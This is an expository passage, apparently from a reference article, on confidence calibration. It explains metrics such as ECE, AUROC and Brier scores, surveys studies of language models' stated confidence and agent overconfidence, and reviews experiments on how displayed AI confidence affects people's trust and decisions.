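The AUROC measures discrimination by comparing each of the 136 correct readings with each of the 64 wrong ones, a total of 8,704 pairs. The correct reading has the higher confidence in 4,240 pairs and the same confidence in 2,864. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (4,240 + 1,432) ÷ 8,704, or 0.65.

The developer could now replace the three figures with 80%, 60% and 50%. This would lower the ECE to 0 and leave the AUROC at 0.65. Giving every film 68%, the program's overall accuracy, would also lower the ECE to 0, but the AUROC would drop to 0.5.

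The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a correct output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The score is 0.221 for the original figures, 0.218 for the constant 68% and 0.202 for the corrected figures.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose half of a program's outputs have 81% confidence and are always right, and the other half have 89% confidence and are right 70% of the time. A single bin from 80% to 90% has an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 85%, so the ECE is 0. If each half has its own bin, the ECE is 0.19.

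### Language models in 2025 and 2026

On some tests, the better models now state their confidence about as well as a person does. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, although one person is a weak baseline for human performance. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it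 was one of Google's newer models at the time.

The same two leading models appear much worse calibrated on harder questions. Scale AI uses the confidence that models state to calculate their calibration error on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The measure resembles the ECE but squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. Scale AI's February 2026 results, reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, show calibration errors of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had an accuracy of 46%, and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an accuracy of 34%. Models do lower their confidence on this exam, as Scale AI had observed with OpenAI's reasoning models in 2025, but evidently not by enough. Flaws in the exam may account for part of the error. An outside review suggested that about 30% of its answers to text-only chemistry and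 biology questions could be incorrect, and a right answer marked as wrong counts as a confident mistake. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, a revised version from September 2026 replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so results on the two versions are not directly comparable.

Newer models still differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions whose relevant evidence was either "clean" or "buried". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. With buried evidence, it gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more, so users could rarely tell from the figure which answers to doubt. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its figures more. Its confidence was close to its accuracy with clean evidence, and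 it was mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

A stated probability can be far too high and still help someone decide what to work on. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each one a probability and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was unclear. The average stated probability for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved only 9.

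The model's probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.513. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always answering 50%. But it ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 would have done well to choose the highest-rated ones, while expecting most of them to fail. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes. The model also chose the problems itself, so the result may not hold for problems that a mathematician supplies.

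### What post-training does to confidence

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through post-training, in which it learns from example conversations, human ratings and automatically graded tasks. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training made its calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern in six newer open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used token probabilities on a general-knowledge test to compare each base model with its post-trained version in the usual chat format. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points on average, but the expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, by about 0.16. For the smaller Gemma 3 model, the ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Post-training caused most of the increase in ECE, and the chat format caused a small part.

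One likely cause is the way developers score answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards creates the same incentive during training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On six other sets of questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

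They then trained the model with a reward that also depends on its stated confidence q:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and stating 60% earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance of being right. With this reward, the ECE on the six other sets fell to 0.21 and the AUROC rose to 0.68, from 0.50 with the right-or-wrong reward. On the training task, accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%.

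Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that a reward combining accuracy and calibration has a built-in conflict, because changes that improve one can worsen the other. This need not contradict Damani and colleagues, whose proof concerns the highest possible reward, not how training reaches it. Ma and colleagues separate the two goals during training and report better calibration with about the same accuracy. Both methods may still fall short, however. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that models trained with either one still tend to state the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers. It proposes replacing the written number with a readout that training can adjust directly.

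### Confidence as a sign of commitment

Evidence also suggests that verbalised confidence partly measures something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models in two stages. Each model first answered a question and, in a separate prompt, rated its confidence. It later received its answer again and had to either submit it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The first-stage prompts did not mention this choice.

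Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for the same confidence ratings. One measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well they separated submitted answers from withheld ones. The second was higher by an average of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, test and prompt. Token probabilities, rescaled on separate questions, showed almost no such difference. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than verbalised confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

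The difference could arise simply because a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence. Confidence would then perfectly predict whether the model submits an answer, however poorly it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbalised confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model would submit the answer (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49). In one of these models, Google's Gemma 4, internal activity just after the answer predicted the later choice to submit or withhold it (AUROC 0.94) much better than it predicted correctness (0.66). Shifting that activity in a direction associated with low verbalised confidence made the model withhold more answers.

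This argument assumes that token probabilities reflect the model's evidence for an answer. They do this less well in models that reason in writing, where verbalised confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons. The argument is therefore strongest for models that don't reason in writing, such as GPT-4o, which are no longer the most capable.

"95% confident" may mainly indicate that the model will keep its answer if questioned. The figure still carries some information about correctness, but asking "are you sure?" may add little, because the reply probably depends on the same internal state. Rescaling could turn 95% into a more accurate 75%, but a wrong answer that ranked above a right one would still rank above it. A user who needs to tell them apart has to look for evidence outside the model, for example by opening the cited source or running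 the code.

### Long tasks

An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, so errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right and nothing corrects a mistake, the whole task has a 67% chance of being right. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) add in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that agents depend on outside tools, and that tool failures create more uncertainty. They argue that methods designed for single answers cannot handle either problem.

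Agents that write software are strongly overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. Another copy of the same model then reviewed each finished piece of code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
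| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell about equally for working and faulty code, so the reviewer got no better at telling the two apart. Rescaling its original estimates brought the ECE down to 0.01, although rescaling can't improve how well the estimates rank working code above faulty code either. With the other two models, the estimates fell more for faulty code, but 100 tasks are too few to rule out chance.

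Confidence figures track accuracy better in research tasks than in programming, at least once the task is finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models search the web for hard-to-find facts and answer expert-level questions, and asked for a confidence figure at every step. The last figure separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. The difference from programming may arise because fitting every clue in a question is strong evidence that an answer is right, whereas faulty code can look fine until someone runs it.

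Halfway through the task, however, none of the signals that Li and colleagues tested exceeded 0.60. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so an early figure may refer to an approach unrelated to the final answer. On one of the web-search tests, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch. Kaddour and colleagues also found early doubt uninformative. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point, in successful and failed runs alike. A supervisor who stopped runs whenever confidence dropped would therefore stop many that would have succeeded. Li and colleagues got better results by letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence was low.

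*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence can help to rank tasks but needs recalibration before anyone reads it as a probability of success.

### How outcome risk scores are made and tested

An outcome risk score predicts an event in the world, so its developers need records of what happened to earlier cases. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which children with a broken wrist will still be in pain after three months. The developers choose this outcome, collect the records of several thousand past patients and note what doctors knew at the time of the injury. A common method, logistic regression, then finds the weight for each fact that best fits the outcomes. With invented weights, the result might be

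s = −3 + 1.2 (if the bone ends have shifted) + 0.8 (if the break reaches the joint)

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

The risk is about 5% for a child with neither feature and 27% for a child with both. Some products show this percentage, while others convert it into points, a rank or a label such as "high".

A model can fit chance patterns in the records it was built on, so developers test it on patients they set aside. A stricter test uses patients from another hospital or a later year. In each test, developers check discrimination, which is whether children who had lasting pain received higher scores than those who did not. They also check calibration, which is whether, for example, about 27% of the children with a score of 27% had lasting pain. AUROC measures discrimination, so a high AUROC does not show that a model is well calibrated.

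The score can pass both tests and still mislead elsewhere. Suppose 20% of the patients at the original hospital had lasting pain, because it treats the worst injuries, and a local clinic with milder cases adopts the score. Only 5% of the clinic's patients have lasting pain. If the two features are as common as before among children with lasting pain, and also among those without it, the odds for every child shrink by the same factor:

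(0.05 ÷ 0.95) ÷ (0.20 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 0.21

A score of 27% corresponds to odds of 0.37. Multiplying the odds by 0.21 gives 0.077, a risk of about 7%. The clinic's doctors would see a figure almost four times too high, although the score still ranked their patients as well as before. The "elevated" mammography label in the first section had a similar problem within one hospital, because the cancer rate among patients given that label varied with their history.

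A score can also become miscalibrated over time. If a better splint halves the rate of lasting pain, a score built on older records will be too high for everyone. Doctors can also change the outcome by acting on the score. Suppose they give physiotherapy to every child who scores above 20%, and it prevents half of the lasting pain in this group. Of 100 children with a score of 27%, only 13 or 14 will then have lasting pain. The score will look badly calibrated, although it correctly predicted the rate without physiotherapy. If the developers retrain it on these records without accounting for the physiotherapy, the new version will give such children lower scores, and some may miss treatment that would have prevented lasting pain.

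A clinic can correct a uniform error by comparing the scores with its own outcomes and changing the constant in the formula, here the −3. It needs enough cases of lasting pain to do this. At a rate of 5%, 100 patients would provide about five cases, too few to tell whether the true rate is closer to 3% or 8%. If the weights are no longer accurate, for instance because the new splint helps only when the bone ends have shifted, changing the constant is not enough and the developers have to refit the model.

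## Experiments that show or hide a confidence figure

Researchers can test whether a confidence figure helps people by showing it to some participants, hiding it from others and comparing their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, did this with 72 people recruited online. Showing the figure affected when participants followed the AI, but it did not make their decisions measurably more accurate.

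### Better-aligned trust without better decisions

Participants saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each fact came with a figure showing how many out of ten people with that attribute earned more than $50,000. Participants earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 people. For each one, they made their own guess, received information about the AI, chose between their guess and the AI's, and then learned the correct answer.

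Half of them saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the AI's accuracy. They also drew eight cases from each of five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so that participants would see enough cases where the AI was unsure.

Without the confidence figure, participants switched to the AI's answer about equally often in all five confidence bands. With it, they switched more often when confidence was above 80%, and there was little difference below that. The same pattern appeared when participants had to decide, without seeing the AI's answer, whether to hand a case over to it. The trust of participants who saw the figure therefore varied with the AI's reliability from case to case, as Lee and See recommend. However, final accuracy did not differ significantly between participants who saw the figure and those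 who didn't.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%, and the AI did better in every confidence band. When the figure was low, participants fell back on their own judgement, which was on average no better than the AI's. Someone with no special insight into a case would have done best to follow the AI even at 55% confidence, so the figure could not have helped them decide.

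At high confidence, the figure encouraged people to follow the AI when it was usually right, but there was little to gain. Switching helps if the AI is right and the person is wrong, and does harm in the opposite case. If someone switches on an additional share of disagreements, without being able to tell the good advice from the bad, then

change in accuracy = additional share × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

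Suppose the figure made participants switch on an additional 20% of disagreements in the top two bands, and that the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate there. Their accuracy would rise by 2 points in those bands, or 0.8 points over all 40 cases. With 36 people in each half of the experiment, a difference of less than about 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed, so the figure may have helped a little.

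The researchers also tried to give people an advantage over the AI. Half the participants knowingly worked with a version that did not use marital status, the most important of the eight facts. Using this version made no significant difference, perhaps because it was almost as accurate as the full one (83% and 84% on ordinary cases). In a second experiment, with only nine people, participants saw a chart instead of a confidence figure, showing how each fact had contributed to the AI's answer. Like people given no extra information, they switched about equally often at all levels of confidence.

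*Why not both?* (2023) found that people benefited from a model's help mainly when they were unsure and the model was highly confident. With the wrist X-ray, this could happen if a doctor who rarely treats children can't tell a growth plate from a fracture, but the software has learned the difference from thousands of children's films. A high confidence figure is useful to her then, but it adds little if she is already certain of the same answer.

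### Stated confidence and observed accuracy

People who have used a system for a while can also judge it by its record. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) asked participants to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Each participant judged 40 cases with a model's help and saw the model's confidence for each one. The researchers varied three things between groups: the model's confidence, its stated accuracy in earlier tests, and its actual accuracy on the cases participants saw.

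Participants with a more confident model thought its predictions were more likely to be right, but they were not reliably more willing to follow them and did not report more trust in the model. In one of Rechkemmer and Yin's analyses, the confidence level explained about 11% of the variation in how likely participants thought the predictions were to be right, and 0.5% or less of the variation in the other measures. Once participants had seen the model at work, its observed accuracy had a larger effect than its confidence on every measure except how likely they thought its predictions were to be right.

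This need not contradict the income experiment, where each participant saw confidence range from 50% to 100% and could use it to tell cases apart. However, participants may have given the model's record too much weight. A model with 80% accuracy has about a 95% chance of getting between 13 and 19 of 20 cases right, so people can learn little about its true accuracy from 20 cases. On the other hand, people can see a record themselves, but they have to trust that a confidence figure is right.

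### Figures that are too high or too low

The confidence figures in the income experiment were accurate. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of inaccurate ones. The study asked 126 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right about 65% of the time, and the researchers scripted the AI's answers so that 70% were right. Three groups of 42 saw the same AI, but the average confidence it displayed differed between groups. Participants practised on 10 photos and then judged another 30, without ever learning the right answers.

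| AI's average confidence | How often participants adopted its advice | Rise in accuracy from first to final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate on average) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

If first answers were right 65% of the time in every group, final accuracy was about 77% with the accurate confidence figures and 72% with the inaccurate ones. The 77% is well above the AI's own 70%, so people and AI had complementary strengths on this task. An error of 10 points in the average confidence figure lowered participants' final accuracy by about 5 points.

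When the figures were too high, participants adopted more of the AI's advice, but their accuracy fell. The AI was right slightly more often than they were, so adopting extra advice at random would have raised their accuracy a little. The fall suggests that the extra advice they adopted was worse than average, probably because the inflated figures led them to accept doubtful answers they would otherwise have rejected. The researchers' measure of over-reliance rose from 28% to 41%. When the figures were too low, their measure of under-reliance rose from 73% to 83%.

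Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised it as such, and most thought the confidence figures were about right. The three groups reported similar levels of trust.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also showed the right answer for each practice photo and, at the end of practice, the AI's overall accuracy. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but this did not lead to better decisions. In the overconfident group, the measure of over-reliance fell from 41% to 32%, while the measure of under-reliance rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy in that group rose by 8.0 points from first to final answer, not significantly more than the 7.2 points without the warning.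 In the underconfident group, it rose by 7.0 points, compared with 6.5 without the warning.

Participants lost trust in the AI's answers, even though these were as accurate as before. In the overconfident group, average trust in its predictions was 4.4, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment. Ideally, participants would have adjusted the figures by 10 points and then used them as the well-calibrated group did. The wording of the warning may have contributed to the loss of trust. Its example was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Anyone who subtracted 20 points from the average figure of 80% would have concluded that the AI was less accurate than they were. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback, because participants received both.

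### A gain of 20 points

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a scripted AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with "well-calibrated" labels and by 2 points on those with "miscalibrated" ones.

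The 20 points are the difference between first and final answers, so they include whatever participants gained from seeing an answer at all. Because everyone saw a label on every puzzle, the effect of showing confidence cannot be separated from that gain. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study were right on about 26%, so its advice would probably have helped even without a label. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy on another hard task rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the prediction of an AI with a past accuracy of about 76%.

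Fregosi and colleagues also use "calibrated" in an unusual sense. They counted a confidence label as calibrated if it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and as miscalibrated in the opposite cases. On the first set of puzzles, the labels therefore separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. This is perfect discrimination rather than calibration, and no real system achieves it. Even a well-calibrated AI makes some errors at high confidence, and this experiment would count each one as miscalibrated.

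Over the whole experiment, the labels were nearly useless. Fifteen puzzles had a high or low label, which correctly indicated whether the AI was right on eight of them and was misleading on the other seven. The labels still influenced participants. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they usually switched to the AI's answer if its label was high and kept their own if it was low. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they usually kept their own whichever label the AI's answer had, but less often if the label was high.

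Misleading labels did harm mainly by causing under-reliance on the AI. One reason may be that few people's first answers were right, so the AI had few chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. If a doctor already reads most X-rays correctly on her own, a wrong AI reading with a high confidence label is more likely to replace a correct one.

The three experiments had different set-ups and asked different questions:

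| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 65% | 75% | accurate figure shown or hidden | none detected |
| Li and colleagues | 65% | 70% | average figure accurate or 10 points off | about 5 points |
| Fregosi and colleagues | about 26% | 50% | label right or wrong about each answer | 18 points |

Much of the contrast comes from what the studies compared, since a wrong label misleads people while hiding an accurate figure only removes some information. Averaged over the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, accuracy rose by about 12 points, but a group without labels might have done just as well. The logic puzzles therefore don't show that displaying confidence helps more than Zhang and colleagues found.

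The tasks also differed. The AI was about 24 points more accurate than people on the puzzles, compared with 10 points on the income task, so good advice could help more on the puzzles. The AI's errors may also have overlapped less with people's in the other two experiments than in Zhang and colleagues' study, which used a real model that struggled with the same cases as people. In the other two, researchers chose which items the AI would get wrong, and these need not have been the ones people found hard. Each puzzle also had the same label for every participant, so some of the 18 points may reflect differences between the puzzles.

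Overstating an AI's confidence can sometimes make people more accurate, according to work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) cited by Fregosi and colleagues. This makes sense if the AI is much better at the task than people who would otherwise ignore it. But in the city experiment, where people and AI were closely matched, inflated figures reduced accuracy.

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 people monitored a model that sorted images. They did better when the model's confidence was closer to its accuracy than when it was highly confident whether it was right or wrong.

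### Learning what a figure means

People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence figure if they find out often enough whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots for one second, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

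The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence meant something different in each. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly at the beginning and end of 50 trials.

| Group | AI was probably right if its confidence was | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | above 25% | 62% | 88% |
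| Reversed | below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to use confidence figures that were too high or too low about as well as standard ones. Reversed figures, where higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, were much harder. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in each other group.

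Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple formula, in which c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance, in the participant's view, that it is right:

ln(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c ÷ (1 − c))

The number b stands for general trust in the AI, and w for how strongly the participant responds to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the participant's error. If she thought the AI had an 87% chance of being right and it was wrong, the error is −0.87.

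At a stated confidence of 50%, the last term is zero, so v depends only on b. Participants in the overconfident group began with a b of about 0.6, which meant they read 50% confidence as a 65% chance of being right. By the end, b had fallen to −1.9, and they read 50% confidence as a 13% chance. At the group's average learning rate, a single wrong answer given at 90% confidence would lower their initial estimate from 65% to about 55%.

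In the reversed group, participants who learned the pattern ended with a negative w, so they trusted the AI less when its confidence figure was higher. The others ended with a w close to zero, which means they had stopped paying attention to the figure, even though it was the only signal they had and was still useful if read in reverse.

The experiment made learning unusually easy. Someone who knew what the figures meant could have correctly judged whether the AI was right in 97% of cases, because right and wrong answers rarely had the same confidence. Real figures, such as those of the programming agents in the previous section, usually don't separate right from wrong answers so well, and neither experience nor rescaling can make up for this.

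Participants also received feedback after every trial. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder if feedback is delayed or missing. In the city experiment without feedback, only about a quarter of those with a miscalibrated AI noticed. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who know nothing about a model's performance judge it partly by how often it agrees with them when they feel sure. This can go wrong if the person and the model make the same mistakes. For example, a doctor who regularly mistakes a certain type of fracture for a growth plate will gain trust in software that does the same.

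Even occasional feedback may take a long time to reveal that a confidence figure is inaccurate. Suppose the X-ray software reports 95% confidence for readings that are right only 80% of the time. A doctor who learns the diagnosis for 20 such readings will find about four errors, when the figure would lead her to expect one. If she learns only one diagnosis in ten, she needs 200 readings to get the same evidence.

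It also matters which cases the doctor gets feedback on. If she rechecks only low-confidence films, as the figure encourages her to do, she may never find the errors in the high-confidence ones. In the dot experiment, seeing such errors did the most to reduce misplaced trust in the overconfident AI. A hospital could deal with this by rechecking a random sample of high-confidence films and telling its doctors the results.

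### Effects on self-confidence

An AI's confidence can also influence how sure people are of their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people guessed incomes from census data, first for 40 cases alone, then for 40 with an AI, and then for 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and had an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own. In every case, they stated their confidence in their own guess before seeing anything from the AI.

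During the second stage, participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's, with some becoming more confident and others less. This happened even when participants only watched the AI make the decisions. If they received no feedback on their answers, the effect continued after the AI was gone. With feedback, the gap between their confidence and the AI's was no longer significantly smaller in the third stage than in the first. The experiment had no group that went through all three stages without an AI, so part of the change may have come from practice.

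The change was for the worse for most participants, because 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI in the second stage. Moving closer to its figure took their confidence further from their accuracy. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time and 72% confident is overconfident by 8 points, or by 14 if the AI's influence raises her confidence to 78%. In the first stage, more accurate participants were also slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but there was no detectable link in the later stages.

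This could affect how people use advice. When the AI acted as an adviser, participants with poorly calibrated self-confidence rejected correct advice more often and made less accurate final decisions, although they also accepted wrong advice less often. The correlations were modest and don't establish that the AI's confidence caused the errors. But a doctor who has become too sure of her own reading may well ignore correct advice from software.

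After people saw advice, their confidence in the final decision moved even closer to the AI's, with an average gap of 3.0 points compared with 7.9 for their first guesses. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar but small effect. Participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Some of this difference could be justified, since cases that are easy for an AI may also be easy for people.

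### Results across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether participants saw the AI's confidence made no significant difference to either result.

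This result is weaker evidence against confidence figures than it may seem, because Vaccaro and colleagues mostly compared different experiments, which also varied in their tasks, participants and AI systems. They grouped experiments that showed accurate, informative figures with those that showed poor ones, so benefits in some could have cancelled out harm in others. The average also gives little information about tasks where people and AI have complementary strengths.

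Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same set-up for several tasks. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

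An analysis of 74 papers suggests that researchers should pay less attention to confidence displays and more to how people and AI divide the work. A later reanalysis of the same papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argues that most of the experiments gave participants little opportunity to learn. Combined performance tended to be better in experiments that told participants the outcomes of their decisions, although the evidence was tentative. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with a benefit when participants also received feedback and with a loss when they did not.

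People may interpret confidence figures better once they have seen how often the AI is right at each level. But feedback alone is probably not enough, since Zhang and colleagues told participants the right answer after every case and still found no gain in accuracy. A more direct test would compare showing and hiding an accurate figure, with and without feedback, on a task where people can correct some of the AI's errors.

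## Percentages, words and frequencies

Most of the experiments in the previous section presented confidence as a percentage, but the logic puzzles used labels such as "high" and the income task used counts out of ten. People do not necessarily understand these formats in the same way, even when they express the same likelihood. Readers interpret even a plain percentage in several ways.

### What people take a percentage to mean

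For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI tools daily or weekly, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. Some mock-ups had a figure of 85% or 30% under the answer. All eight participants wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the figure meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One woman thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several participants switched between meanings during the interview. The mock-ups may have encouraged some of these readings, since one described the rating as a measure of source quality.

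What a figure such as 85% means matters once someone acts on it. Suppose an answer about a drug contains ten statements, and any wrong one could do harm. If 85% is the chance that the whole answer is right, most such answers contain no error. If it is the share of the answer that is right, one or two of the ten statements are wrong, and the user has to find them. If it is the chance that each statement is right, the chance that all ten are right is about 20%, provided that the errors are independent. A user who believes that the AI has already verified the answer has no reason to check it in any of these cases.

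People also misunderstand percentages in weather forecasts. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain means. Meteorologists mean that it will rain on 3 out of 10 days with the same weather conditions. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this answer, compared with only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. The most common answer in the four European cities was that it would rain 30% of the time, and others thought that it would rain in 30% of the region. When people explained the forecast in their own words, a few said that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

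Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the confusion to a missing reference class, the set of cases a percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients they had a 30 to 50% chance of developing a sexual problem if they took Prozac. He meant three to five in ten patients would have one. Many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters. For an AI's confidence figure, the reference class is all the outputs to which the system gives that figure, but a user who sees only "85% confident" has to guess this.

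People who had lived with percentage forecasts for a larger part of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right meaning (a correlation of 0.2). The wording of the options also affects how many people appear confused. A 1980 study in Oregon offered longer and more precise descriptions, and only 3% of participants chose the "time" option and 3% the "area" option. More than half made a subtler mistake, thinking the forecast referred to rain somewhere in the area instead of at any given point. According to the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), many people still took the figure to describe an area or a length of time.

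A misreading doesn't always lead to a different decision. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked at what chance of rain people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among those who understood the forecast, 54% among those who thought it referred to time and 51% among those who thought it referred to the region. The harm could be greater with a chatbot, because someone who mistakes its confidence for proof that the answer has been checked may skip a check she would otherwise have made.

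Saying which set of answers a percentage refers to would remove much of the ambiguity. A chatbot could display "about 85 of 100 answers with this rating are right" or "about 15 of 100 answers with this rating are wrong", and the two wordings may affect people differently. The developer can support either statement only by testing the ratings against the system's record.

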